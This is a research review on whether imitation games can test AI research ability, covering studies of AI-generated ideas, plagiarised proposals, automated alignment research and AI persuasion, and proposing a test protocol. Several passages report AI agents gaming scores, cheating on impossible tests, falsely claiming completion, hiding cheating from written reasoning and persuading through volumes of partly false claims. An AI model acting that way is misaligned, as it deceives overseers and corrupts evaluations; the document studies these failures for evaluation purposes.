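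The same team then tested the ideas in practice. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out. Of the 43 ideas, 24 came from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the results. The table gives the average scores out of 10 for these 43 ideas.

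| Measure | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The overall score dropped by 2.0 points for the AI ideas and 0.6 for the human ideas. Stricter reviewers in the second round can't explain the difference, because the human ideas kept almost the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The human ideas also finished ahead on every measure, but with only 43 projects that lead was not statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that the proposals made the AI ideas look better than they were, but weaker evidence that the AI ideas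 were worse than the human ones.

Poor execution probably wasn't the cause, since people carried out both sets of ideas and reviewers rated the quality of the code equally. The problem was the choice of what to try. When reviewers saw only a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that everything depended on how the experiments turned out. Once they had results, they noticed that some methods barely beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run.

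A judge in an imitation game who asks for a promising experiment has to guess how well it will turn out, as the study's first reviewers did when they scored proposals before the experiments were run. In most comparisons, those scores only weakly predicted a proposal's scores after the experiments. Among the AI's ideas, the proposals that reviewers found most exciting even tended to become the less exciting projects. The study covered one kind of research and a model that is now old, so newer systems may choose better. But it shows how experts can find two sets of proposals equally convincing when one set holds up much less well. In that situation, passing the test hardly raises the odds that a system can do research.

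### Borrowed methods

Some of the AI's ideas that seemed novel were not. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents with a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' system. The other 14 were examples published by developers of such systems, including four from Si and colleagues.

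The experts found that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either copied an existing method step by step or took a large part of their method from a few earlier papers without credit. The researchers who wrote those earlier papers confirmed all 12 cases. The figure was 36% when it included claims whose source authors could not be reached. The published examples had a higher rate of confirmed cases (5 of 14) than the new documents (7 of 36), although developers had presumably chosen to publish them because they looked good.

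One of Si and colleagues' examples was a proposal to measure a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". The method matched one in a 2023 paper part for part, except that the paper called the graph a weighted adjacency matrix. The expert reviewers in the earlier study missed this, probably because they were judging how novel and feasible the ideas were and had no reason to look for a source.

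The experts did not search human-written proposals in the same way, so the study can't show that the AI borrowed more often than people do. Telling them to assume plagiarism may also have made them too ready to find it, and in four cases the supposed source's own authors lowered the score by two or more points on a five-point scale. The 12 confirmed cases are still a warning for anyone running an imitation game, because specialist reviewers missed the copying. They are real examples of what Block described with his chess player who copies grandmasters' moves. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin also missed all 36 deliberately plagiarised proposals that the researchers tested it on.

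Gupta and Pruthi also found that a simple word-counting program could tell the titles of AI proposals from those of human papers 94% of the time. This is consistent with the experts' 50%, since nobody had restyled the titles and the program compared proposals with published papers. The result shows that a text can be easy to recognise as AI-written for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research.

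### AI-written papers in peer review

Peer reviewers judge a finished piece of work, so acceptance might seem better evidence of research ability than a good conversation. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two best-known successes. The AI Scientist-v2, built by the company Sakana, produced three manuscripts for a workshop at a 2025 machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. The developers reported both results themselves, though outside reviewers judged the papers.

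People helped prepare Zochi's manuscript and write the rebuttal, in which authors answer reviewers' objections, so the paper's acceptance does not show that Zochi could have defended it alone. The rebuttal is the part of peer review that most resembles an imitation game.

Kirgis and colleagues give several reasons to treat a paper's acceptance as weak evidence of an AI system's research ability. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Generating papers is also cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If, for illustration, each weak paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

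AI-written papers also fail, sometimes for crude reasons. HeadTopics' *AI生成論文のIEEE Access投稿失敗と科学プロセスの変革*, a weak source because it is a news aggregator's summary, describes two that the engineering journal IEEE Access rejected. The first looked plausible but cited papers that did not exist. An agent system called FARS wrote the second in a day, and the journal objected that most of the paper's references were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed. Some of the paper's figures contained random dots and lines with meaningless labels.

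The largest recent collection of AI-written papers comes from an experiment that ran from August to November 2026. According to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in 12 weeks. An agent is a language model that can run programs and use other tools over many steps. The agents criticised one another's plans and set up a journal whose reviewers read the papers and reran the experiments.

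Two AI judges then compared 202 of these papers with similar human preprints without being told which were which. They scored the agents' papers higher for experimental rigour (9.0 out of 10 against 7.0) and for how well the evidence supported the claims (9.3 against 7.2), but scored the human papers slightly higher for novelty (7.5 against 7.1) and significance (7.3 against 7.0). Human specialists might have scored them quite differently. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI reviews focus on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than expert reviews do, so the human papers' small lead in novelty is probably the least reliable of these figures.

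People chose the agents' general research directions, and the agents often settled on familiar topics and small variations of existing tests. People also had to sort through the 936 studies to find the ones that deserved attention. That sorting takes domain discrimination, which Collins expects language models to lack, but the experiment did not test whether the agents could have done it themselves.

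### Two questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues wanted judges who knew a question well enough not to be fooled by a merely plausible paper. They asked researchers who had written two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to give an agent their central question and then grade its paper as conference reviewers. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a type of model that works with tables have changed in character since its training. Neither submission was public, so the agents could not look up the findings.

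The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing credit. They did all the engineering without help. They searched the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When asked beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

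The authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. But both authors found the agents' opening ideas reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. If they had only talked to the agents on the first day about how to tackle the problem, they might well have mistaken the agents for colleagues.

The agents went wrong when their first ideas ran into trouble. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to one method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using data with changes it had created artificially. It then argued that no detector of the kind it had been asked for could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The main weaknesses were therefore in how the agents chose and interpreted evidence. The agents also finished with more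 than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents' reviews of their own work come closest in these studies to a direct comparison of how well they discuss research and how well they do it. Each agent could send its draft to a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a referee. These copies never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. One objected, for example, that the agent had "hand-picked" the personality traits it studied, as did the human grader. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not go back and choose better data.

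A judge who asked such a model to criticise the paper might therefore have been impressed, but would have learned little about whether the model could do better research. The AI reviews also listed the faults that ruined the papers among many minor ones, whereas the human experts singled them out. Collins, too, left open how serious his objection to Barish was. Because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the AI reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

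Two papers are a very small sample. The two graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the question in their own way, and are co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They also required a paper, which may have pushed the agents towards writing up a negative result. However, the team published the reviews and many of the logs, and a second run on one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures, although it found real data. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

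### Ten alignment failures with a score

In August 2026, a month after the first version of that study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a much more favourable result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three were at Anthropic or its fellowship programme. The group also used Claude Opus 4.8, but gave it problems with a measurable answer. They asked the agents to find training methods that would reduce ten known faults in language models, such as agreeing with whatever a user believes. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, read one another's results and tested their methods on small models. Each test allowed about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

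Several benchmarks, or standard tests, measured each fault. The score for each benchmark was:

Share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If a model resisted 40% of harmful requests before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

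The agents improved the score for all ten faults. Their leading methods also beat the untrained model on a further, unseen benchmark, and selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. This makes it unlikely that the gains came only from learning to satisfy particular tests. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% in an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

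To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

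The contest favored the agents. The researchers submitted 30 ideas, about four for each fault, and never saw a score before submitting. The agents' best result came from about 150 scored attempts, each of which could build on the ones before. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on general abilities, but a second attempt might have fixed this. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good the winning method is. If 150 methods were equally good, and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the top method would appear about five points better than it was.

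Chen and colleagues acknowledge these differences and say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The result shows that agents can try and improve methods faster than people can, and at about $4 an hour rather than $150, but not that they have better ideas. Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as those that chose their own direction, so the starting idea seems to have mattered little, at least on these problems. For each fault, the agents mostly converged on an approach already prominent in the literature. For example, 98% of their methods for reducing excessive agreement had the model learn from better answers it had written itself.

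The same model thus succeeded in one study and failed in the other. The studies differed in many ways, but the most likely reason is that Chen and colleagues had already done the part of the work that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed at. Chen and colleagues had decided what to measure and what would count as success, and a separate program gave a score after every attempt. An agent that gave up too early on a good idea, or misread a result, would soon see another agent's higher score.

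Cheating can make an AI system's score unreliable. Chen and colleagues checked the records of 1,601 methods, found cheating in 39 (2.4%), and excluded those. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In others, an agent had tried to copy the format of the tests or mislead the program that approved its plans.

Much alignment research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some important alignment tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so automated research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction and do not claim that their result extends to such tasks. Laboratories would also most want to rely on an expert panel's impression for these tasks, since they would have little other evidence.

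### How often people step in

Laboratories can also count how often their researchers have to step in to help an agent. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a claim based on OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI defines such an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

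Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The figure doesn't distinguish a quick clarification from help that saved the task, so it can't show how much of the thinking people did. It also excludes failures. If 70 of 100 such tasks had succeeded, for instance, agents would have completed fewer than 35 of the 100 unaided. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are probably more common in open-ended work.

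People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. This fits the other studies, in which agents were strongest at engineering and people chose the question. But the agents may have written little planning only because researchers rarely asked for it.

OpenAI also reports that attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' office hours, where researchers could ask for help with failing experiments, and that one team stopped holding them. Colleagues report that agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting. Researchers seem to have begun choosing an AI over a colleague for this sort of technical conversation, and they find out quickly whether its advice works.

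### Research ability that a conversation would miss

An AI system can also be better at doing expert work than at discussing it, as MYCIN was, so a system that does useful research could still fail an imitation game. Mathematicians can check a model's proof, such as the one on Erdős's distance question, without asking the model anything about it.

Today's agents converse far better than MYCIN, but they don't always explain their research well. Both graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study complained about the writing, even after the team had told the agents to make it more accessible. One called it "dense and heavily hedged", and the other could not quickly tell what was important. A judge who read such answers in an imitation game would probably identify the AI at once, but she would learn nothing from the prose about the agents' engineering, which was good. Better instructions might remove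 this sign, as a persona did for GPT-4.5 in Jones and Bergen's games.

A harder problem is deciding whom the judge should question. In Chen and colleagues' study, five agents did the research with a shared forum, a ranking of results and a literature survey. Each agent began every attempt in a new session and relied on a file of notes about what it had tried. When the team removed the forum in one test, the share of the gap closed fell from 23% to 17%, and without the literature survey it fell from 29% to 21%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the results are only suggestive. But if part of the ability comes from this setup, a judge who questions one copy of the model without the notes or the forum is testing something less capable than the system that did the research.

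An agent might give a disappointing account of its success, even with its notes. Before each test, it had to write a short paper explaining its method and the reasons for it, but it also wrote these papers for methods that failed. If a judge asked why the winning method was better than the others, an accurate answer might be that it scored highest out of 150. A physicist might think that answer came from a pretender, even though the method works.

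Similarly, some people who use AI to write their papers cannot answer questions about them. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an editor at the machine-learning journal TMLR who asked authors basic questions about papers that looked AI-written, such as what a symbol stood for or which part of the text supported a claim in the abstract. The authors could not answer. Their failure is good evidence that they had not done the work themselves, but much weaker evidence about whether the work was sound or whether the system that wrote it could have answered.

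## Testing an AI against alignment researchers

An imitation game tests talk, so it should reveal more about an AI's ability to do alignment research if more of that research consists of talk. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the work is talk, and researchers disagree about what the share should be.

### How much of the research is argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they check whether a number improved, as Chen and colleagues did when their agents tried to raise benchmark scores. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data. He puts most experiments on models in this category. One example is a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which found that training a model not to state bad intentions in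 its written reasoning hid its cheating but did not remove it. In conceptual research, no experiment or proof can settle the question in time, so people have to think and argue about it. His examples include early proposals to supervise AI systems by having them debate each other, attempts to define agency, and overall plans for building safe systems.

Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people can check it, not on the kind of thinking it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. Research on a question can also change category. Researchers could once only argue about whether a model might deceive its developers about its aims, but they can now run some experiments on it.

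According to Carlsmith, some people think conceptual research is almost the only kind of alignment research that matters, while others think it hardly matters. He expects that building a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, will require a good deal of conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts without any major conceptual advance. He would automate experimental research first, because people can evaluate it, and then use that automated research to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human like philosophy*, he still accepts that alignment may need a lot of conceptual research.

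Experiments also depend on argument, so counting conceptual papers would understate its role. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of using an AI to search for situations in which another model misbehaves. Someone has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situations and how to interpret the model's behaviour. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about situations too dangerous to test.

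A reader made a similar objection to Carlsmith in the LessWrong comment thread *Can we safely automate alignment research*. The reader had found two figures for how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would probably have confirmed both. The reader thought the shorter figure measured how fast the chemical drifted out of the gap between the cells, which scientists had mistaken for reabsorption. Noticing such a mistake takes conceptual thinking, and the reader expected that some alignment experiments also fail to measure what researchers think they do. Carlsmith agreed that science needs a lot of this thinking, but replied that an experiment could probably test the explanation once someone had suggested it.

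In an imitation game, a judge who simply asks for criticism of an analysis will notice the good points an AI makes but not the ones it overlooks. A researcher can usually check whether the AI is right that something is missing, but she can't check that nothing is missing when it says the analysis looks good. The judge therefore needs some examples whose flaws she already knows.

### Where talking comes closest to doing

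There is a fairly good case that a conversation can test conceptual research, since a player can produce a new argument in front of the judge. Carlsmith found the best models of early 2025 better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and useful for thinking through conceptual questions. He adds that philosophers often agree on whether an argument is new or an objection is strong, even when they disagree about the larger question. If alignment researchers agree as often, a panel of them could recognise good conceptual work.

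But the panel's verdict is also least reliable on conceptual research. Without an experiment to settle a question, the judges have only their own opinion of the arguments. Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of evaluating such work, because disagreements in philosophy and about the future last much longer than those in the experimental sciences. If judges can't tell an AI's conceptual arguments from a colleague's, the two are about equally convincing to them, but both could be wrong.

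A conversation also leaves out much of what makes someone good at conceptual research. A researcher has to choose which problem to spend a year on, but in an imitation game the judge chooses the problem for both players. A researcher also has to know when to give up an idea. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study started sensibly but were bad at this.

Alignment research also involves keeping a long argument coherent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a hypothetical set of ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing aims of its own. Suppose each paper alone would halve the odds that it is. Ten independent papers would cut the odds about a thousandfold, but if all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave, together they might do little more than halve the odds once. A judge could discuss any one of the papers for an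 hour without finding anything wrong.

Carlsmith also explains why the same words can be weaker evidence when they come from an AI. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and the suspect seems unlikely to have invented something so elaborate. But a superintelligent suspect could easily have invented it. Similarly, researchers often have good reason to think a colleague is trying to do good research, but may lack such evidence about an AI.

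These weaknesses matter because laboratories may want to hand over this kind of work. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers letting AI systems do nearly all the work of developing their successors and managing the risks. It argues that such systems would have to be competent at "hard to check, messy, and conceptually confusing work". It also discusses handing over some tasks while people keep others, so a laboratory whose AI did well at one kind of work would not have to trust it with everything.

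### Choosing the practitioners

The organisers of a test must decide which researchers the AI should be able to pass for a colleague of. Carlsmith raises the same problem when he asks who decides what counts as research at the level of the best experts. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky said that people had argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, and could not work out who was right, although Yudkowsky considered both himself and Christiano honest.

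Collins's definition doesn't require an expert to be right, so Yudkowsky and Christiano can both be practitioners if the field's members treat them as such. One workable rule would count someone as a practitioner if she has completed some alignment research in the past two years and at least two researchers at other organisations would ask for her opinion on it. This would exclude some capable newcomers, but the organisers wouldn't have to settle the field's disputes.

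Disputes among alignment researchers could still distort the results. A judge who thinks that only experiments matter might mistake a real conceptual researcher for a pretender. Organisers could check for this by first asking judges to distinguish researchers who hold the opposite view from fluent outsiders. If the judges can't, the field contains at least two communities for the purposes of the game, and the organisers should report a separate result for each, because an AI might pass with one and fail with the other.

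Recruitment is also a problem because alignment is a young field with few experts. Judges may recognise a player by her favourite argument, as experts on Dennett recognised his phrasing. The organisers could avoid pairing judges with people they have worked with, and discard any game in which the judge says she knows who a player is.

Clymer (2025), in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, imagines giving safety work to a varied population of AI imitations of Yudkowsky. They would probably go wrong in slightly different ways, so they might notice and repair one another's faults, though Clymer says he doesn't know whether they could. Because this plan depends on imitating a particular person, it would make sense to ask judges who know Yudkowsky's thinking to tell an imitation from him. However, a few hours of matching answers would be weak evidence about how the imitation would behave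 on the six-month tasks Clymer has in mind.

### Stating an opponent's view

In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a related game, which he called an ideological Turing test. The economist Paul Krugman had claimed that liberals could explain conservatives' views but that conservatives could not explain liberals'. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on which one was not really a liberal. Krugman would face the same test among libertarians.

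The pretender in Collins and Evans's test usually lacks the group's training. In Caplan's test, the pretender has similar training but rejects the group's conclusions, so the test shows whether someone can state an opponent's view well enough that its supporters accept it as their own. It isn't meant to show whether the person is a good economist.

Alignment researchers could use an imitation game to test one part of an AI's judgement. The AI would first play someone who thinks only conceptual research matters, then someone who thinks it is nearly irrelevant, each time before judges who hold that view. If it passed both times, it could probably explain each side fairly to a newcomer or a funder. But the organisers would still not know which side it would take when a laboratory had to decide what to fund, or whether it would give the same advice a week later.

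The game also needs human players for comparison. If many good researchers can't pass as their opponents, failing is weak evidence of poor research ability. An AI might do better than these researchers simply because it has read both sides' arguments and is not annoyed by either.

### Published and private discussion

A model has probably read a lot of what alignment researchers say in public. Carlsmith notes that keeping the alignment debate from a model would require a substantial departure from the usual practice of training on internet text. His own exchange with a reader about nerve cells is online, so if a judge asked what was wrong with his categories, a model could produce the reader's objection and Carlsmith's reply without having thought of either.

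Models have mostly not been trained on what researchers say inside laboratories, such as why a team dropped a project or which results nobody could reproduce. If Collins is right about domain discrimination, questions about these matters should expose a model most easily. The organisers would still need to ask the developer whether the model had been trained on any internal messages.

A player may also fail a private question only because they were not there. An excellent researcher at a university would not know why a team at Anthropic abandoned a project last spring. The organisers should therefore put the same questions to researchers from outside the laboratory. If those researchers do as badly as the AI on a question, it tests access to inside information.

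A fairer question gives both players the private background first. The judge could describe what a team tried and found, then ask what the players would do next. Neither player can look up what the team did or benefit from having worked there. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* recommends using research problems that people solved after a model's training data ended, because the answers are known but can't have been in that data. Older models have earlier cut-off dates, so they can be tested on more of these problems.

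### Judges who respond to persuasion

An AI might also win judges over by arguing weak points well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first study, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100. They then spent a median of 14 minutes exchanging messages with a person or an AI that tried to raise their rating. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance, but the AI systems still moved ratings 4.6 points further than they did.

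The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the quantity of what they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's ratings moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing inaccuracy, as the share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether they thought the partner had made things up.

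The participants were members of the public giving opinions on policy, not specialists judging whether someone was a colleague. Alignment researchers would probably catch more of the false claims. The AI systems' lead was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 for those who knew less), which is consistent with this, but even the best-informed were not experts. The study still gives organisers a reason to check what their judges are responding to.

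One precaution is to give both players the same word limit and delay their answers by similar amounts. Participants rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one, so the limit would make the AI harder to recognise as well as less persuasive. That is acceptable in a test of expertise, since speed and length don't show whether a player understands the field.

Organisers can also test the judges by having some mark an original answer, others the same answer with five true but irrelevant claims added, and others a version in which one important claim is false. If the padding raises the marks and the false claim doesn't lower them, the judges are responding to volume. Organisers could also ask judges to mark some transcripts again after several months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their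 ratings had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A judge's good opinion of an AI might fade in the same way once she has had time to think about its answers.

### A proposed protocol

Nobody has run the protocol proposed below. It combines an imitation game with four tests of judgement and research, so that one test can reveal a weakness that another misses.

The game has four kinds of player:

- the AI under test
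- 20 alignment researchers, who are the non-pretenders
- 10 fluent non-researchers, such as journalists, funders and forum regulars who have followed the field for years without doing research in it
- a weaker AI that discusses alignment well but has already failed at open-ended research, as the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did

The non-researchers' results show how often the judges credit expertise to a person who can only talk about the subject. The weaker AI's results show how often they do so for a machine, which the panel would otherwise have to guess. Both AIs receive the same style instructions, so that a better persona can't explain a difference between them.

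Thirty other researchers act as judges, with equal numbers from the experimental and conceptual sides of the field. Each plays 12 one-hour games, four against each kind of pretender, with a different researcher as the non-pretender each time. The first half of each game covers published work and the second half covers unpublished results, with the background supplied. The judge guesses after each half and can't answer "don't know". This gives 120 final guesses for each kind of pretender, equivalent to about 92 independent guesses if those by the same judge are slightly correlated (0.1). The organisers could rule out a true rate of 60% correct guesses if half the final guesses were right, but not if 55% were. The games would take about 840 hours of people's time.

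**Prediction.** Every player reads descriptions of 20 finished but unpublished experiments, each with two possible outcomes, and predicts the results. Someone guessing at random would average 10 right and get 15 or more only about 2% of the time. Players also say what they would do next after each possible outcome, because a correct prediction can be lucky.

In the marking task, every player marks 40 unlabelled answers to technical questions. Some are correct but clumsily written, and others are wrong but specific and confident. Checkers who know the correct answers then check whether the player gave them higher marks. A player who has learned only the field's style will probably prefer the confident answers.

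**Sorting proposals.** Every player sorts 40 unpublished research proposals into those worth pursuing and those not. Half are experimental, and the organisers know whether each method worked when someone tried it. The other 20 are conceptual, and the organisers have put a serious flaw into 10 of them. Carlsmith similarly suggests deliberately writing subtly bad philosophical arguments to test methods of supervision. The sound proposals matter as much as the flawed ones, because a player who objects to everything will find every flaw and still be useless as a reviewer. Players also name the most serious flaw in each proposal they reject.

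In a separate question, players predict which drafts the panel would ignore. This tests domain discrimination, and a player could do well at it but badly at the main task. The panel might ignore a good idea because it came from an unfamiliar research direction, and a player who knew the field well would predict that.

In the research phase, the AI and at least five researchers work for 12 weeks on the same two problems, with equal budgets. The AI uses its full set-up, including any notes and any copies of itself that it works with, because that is the system a laboratory would use.

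The experimental problem begins partway through a real project, shortly before its main idea failed. Starting there would show whether a player notices that the idea isn't working, and what the player tries instead. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes giving agents the documents, meeting notes and code from a finished project and comparing how well they continue it with how well people do. A separate program should hold the final test data, as in Chen and colleagues' study, so that no player can tune a method to that data.

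One small part of the experimental problem should be impossible. The same paper reports that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. A researcher who reports that she couldn't do something is more useful than one who hides it, and an ordinary conversation gives a player little chance to do either.

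For the conceptual problem, each player chooses a question, defends an answer, and receives a new objection every week. Graders from both sides of the field, who don't know which player wrote what, judge whether the question was worth asking. They also check whether the player gives up claims that an objection has refuted, and whether its claims in week 12 are consistent with those it still holds from week 2. The graders will sometimes disagree, so the organisers should publish their marks separately.

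### Reading the results

Organisers should decide in advance what scores count as matching the researchers. They should look at the comparison players' results before those of the AI under test. If the judges couldn't catch the non-researchers or the weaker AI, their failure to catch the AI under test means little.

| Imitation game | Prediction, marking and sorting | Research | What the results support |
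|---|---|---|---|
| Judges miss the AI, the non-researchers and the weaker AI | No better than the non-researchers | Poor | Fluency at most |
| Judges miss the AI on published work but catch it on unpublished results | No better than the non-researchers | Poor | Command of the public discussion |
| Judges miss the AI but catch the non-researchers and the weaker AI | No better than the non-researchers | Poor | Unusual fluency, perhaps helped by persuasion |
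| Judges miss the AI but catch the non-researchers and the weaker AI | As good as the researchers | Poor | Sound technical judgement without the ability to carry out a project |
| Judges miss the AI but catch the non-researchers and the weaker AI | As good as the researchers | As good as the researchers | Ability to do the kinds of research tested |
| Judges catch the AI | As good as the researchers | As good as the researchers | Research ability with a recognisable way of talking |
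| Either result | No better than the non-researchers | Good only when a program scores each attempt | Skill at searching for solutions once someone else has defined success |

An AI that showed sound technical judgement but could not carry out a project would most closely match Collins and Evans's interactional expertise. Before concluding this, the organisers should find out why the project failed. If the AI chose good experiments and then lost its notes, a better set-up might be enough for it to complete the project. If it recognised flaws in other people's drafts and then built its own project on the same flaws, it is not yet applying its judgement to its own work.

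The AI may also do well at experimental work and badly at conceptual work, or the reverse. The first result would suit Carlsmith's plan, which starts by automating the experiments. The second should make researchers more suspicious, because the conceptual marks depend on the graders' opinions and the outcomes of the experimental task don't. The drafts with planted flaws would then be the best check on those marks. If the AI had missed most of the flaws, its high marks for conceptual work would probably reflect how convincing the graders found that work.

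When judges identify the AI, their reasons count against its competence only if they concern the substance of its answers. If most of the reasons concern style, the organisers can change the AI's instructions and repeat the game with new judges, but they should make the same change for the weaker AI. If the new judges fail to identify either system, the change has hidden a stylistic clue but is not evidence that either system understands more.
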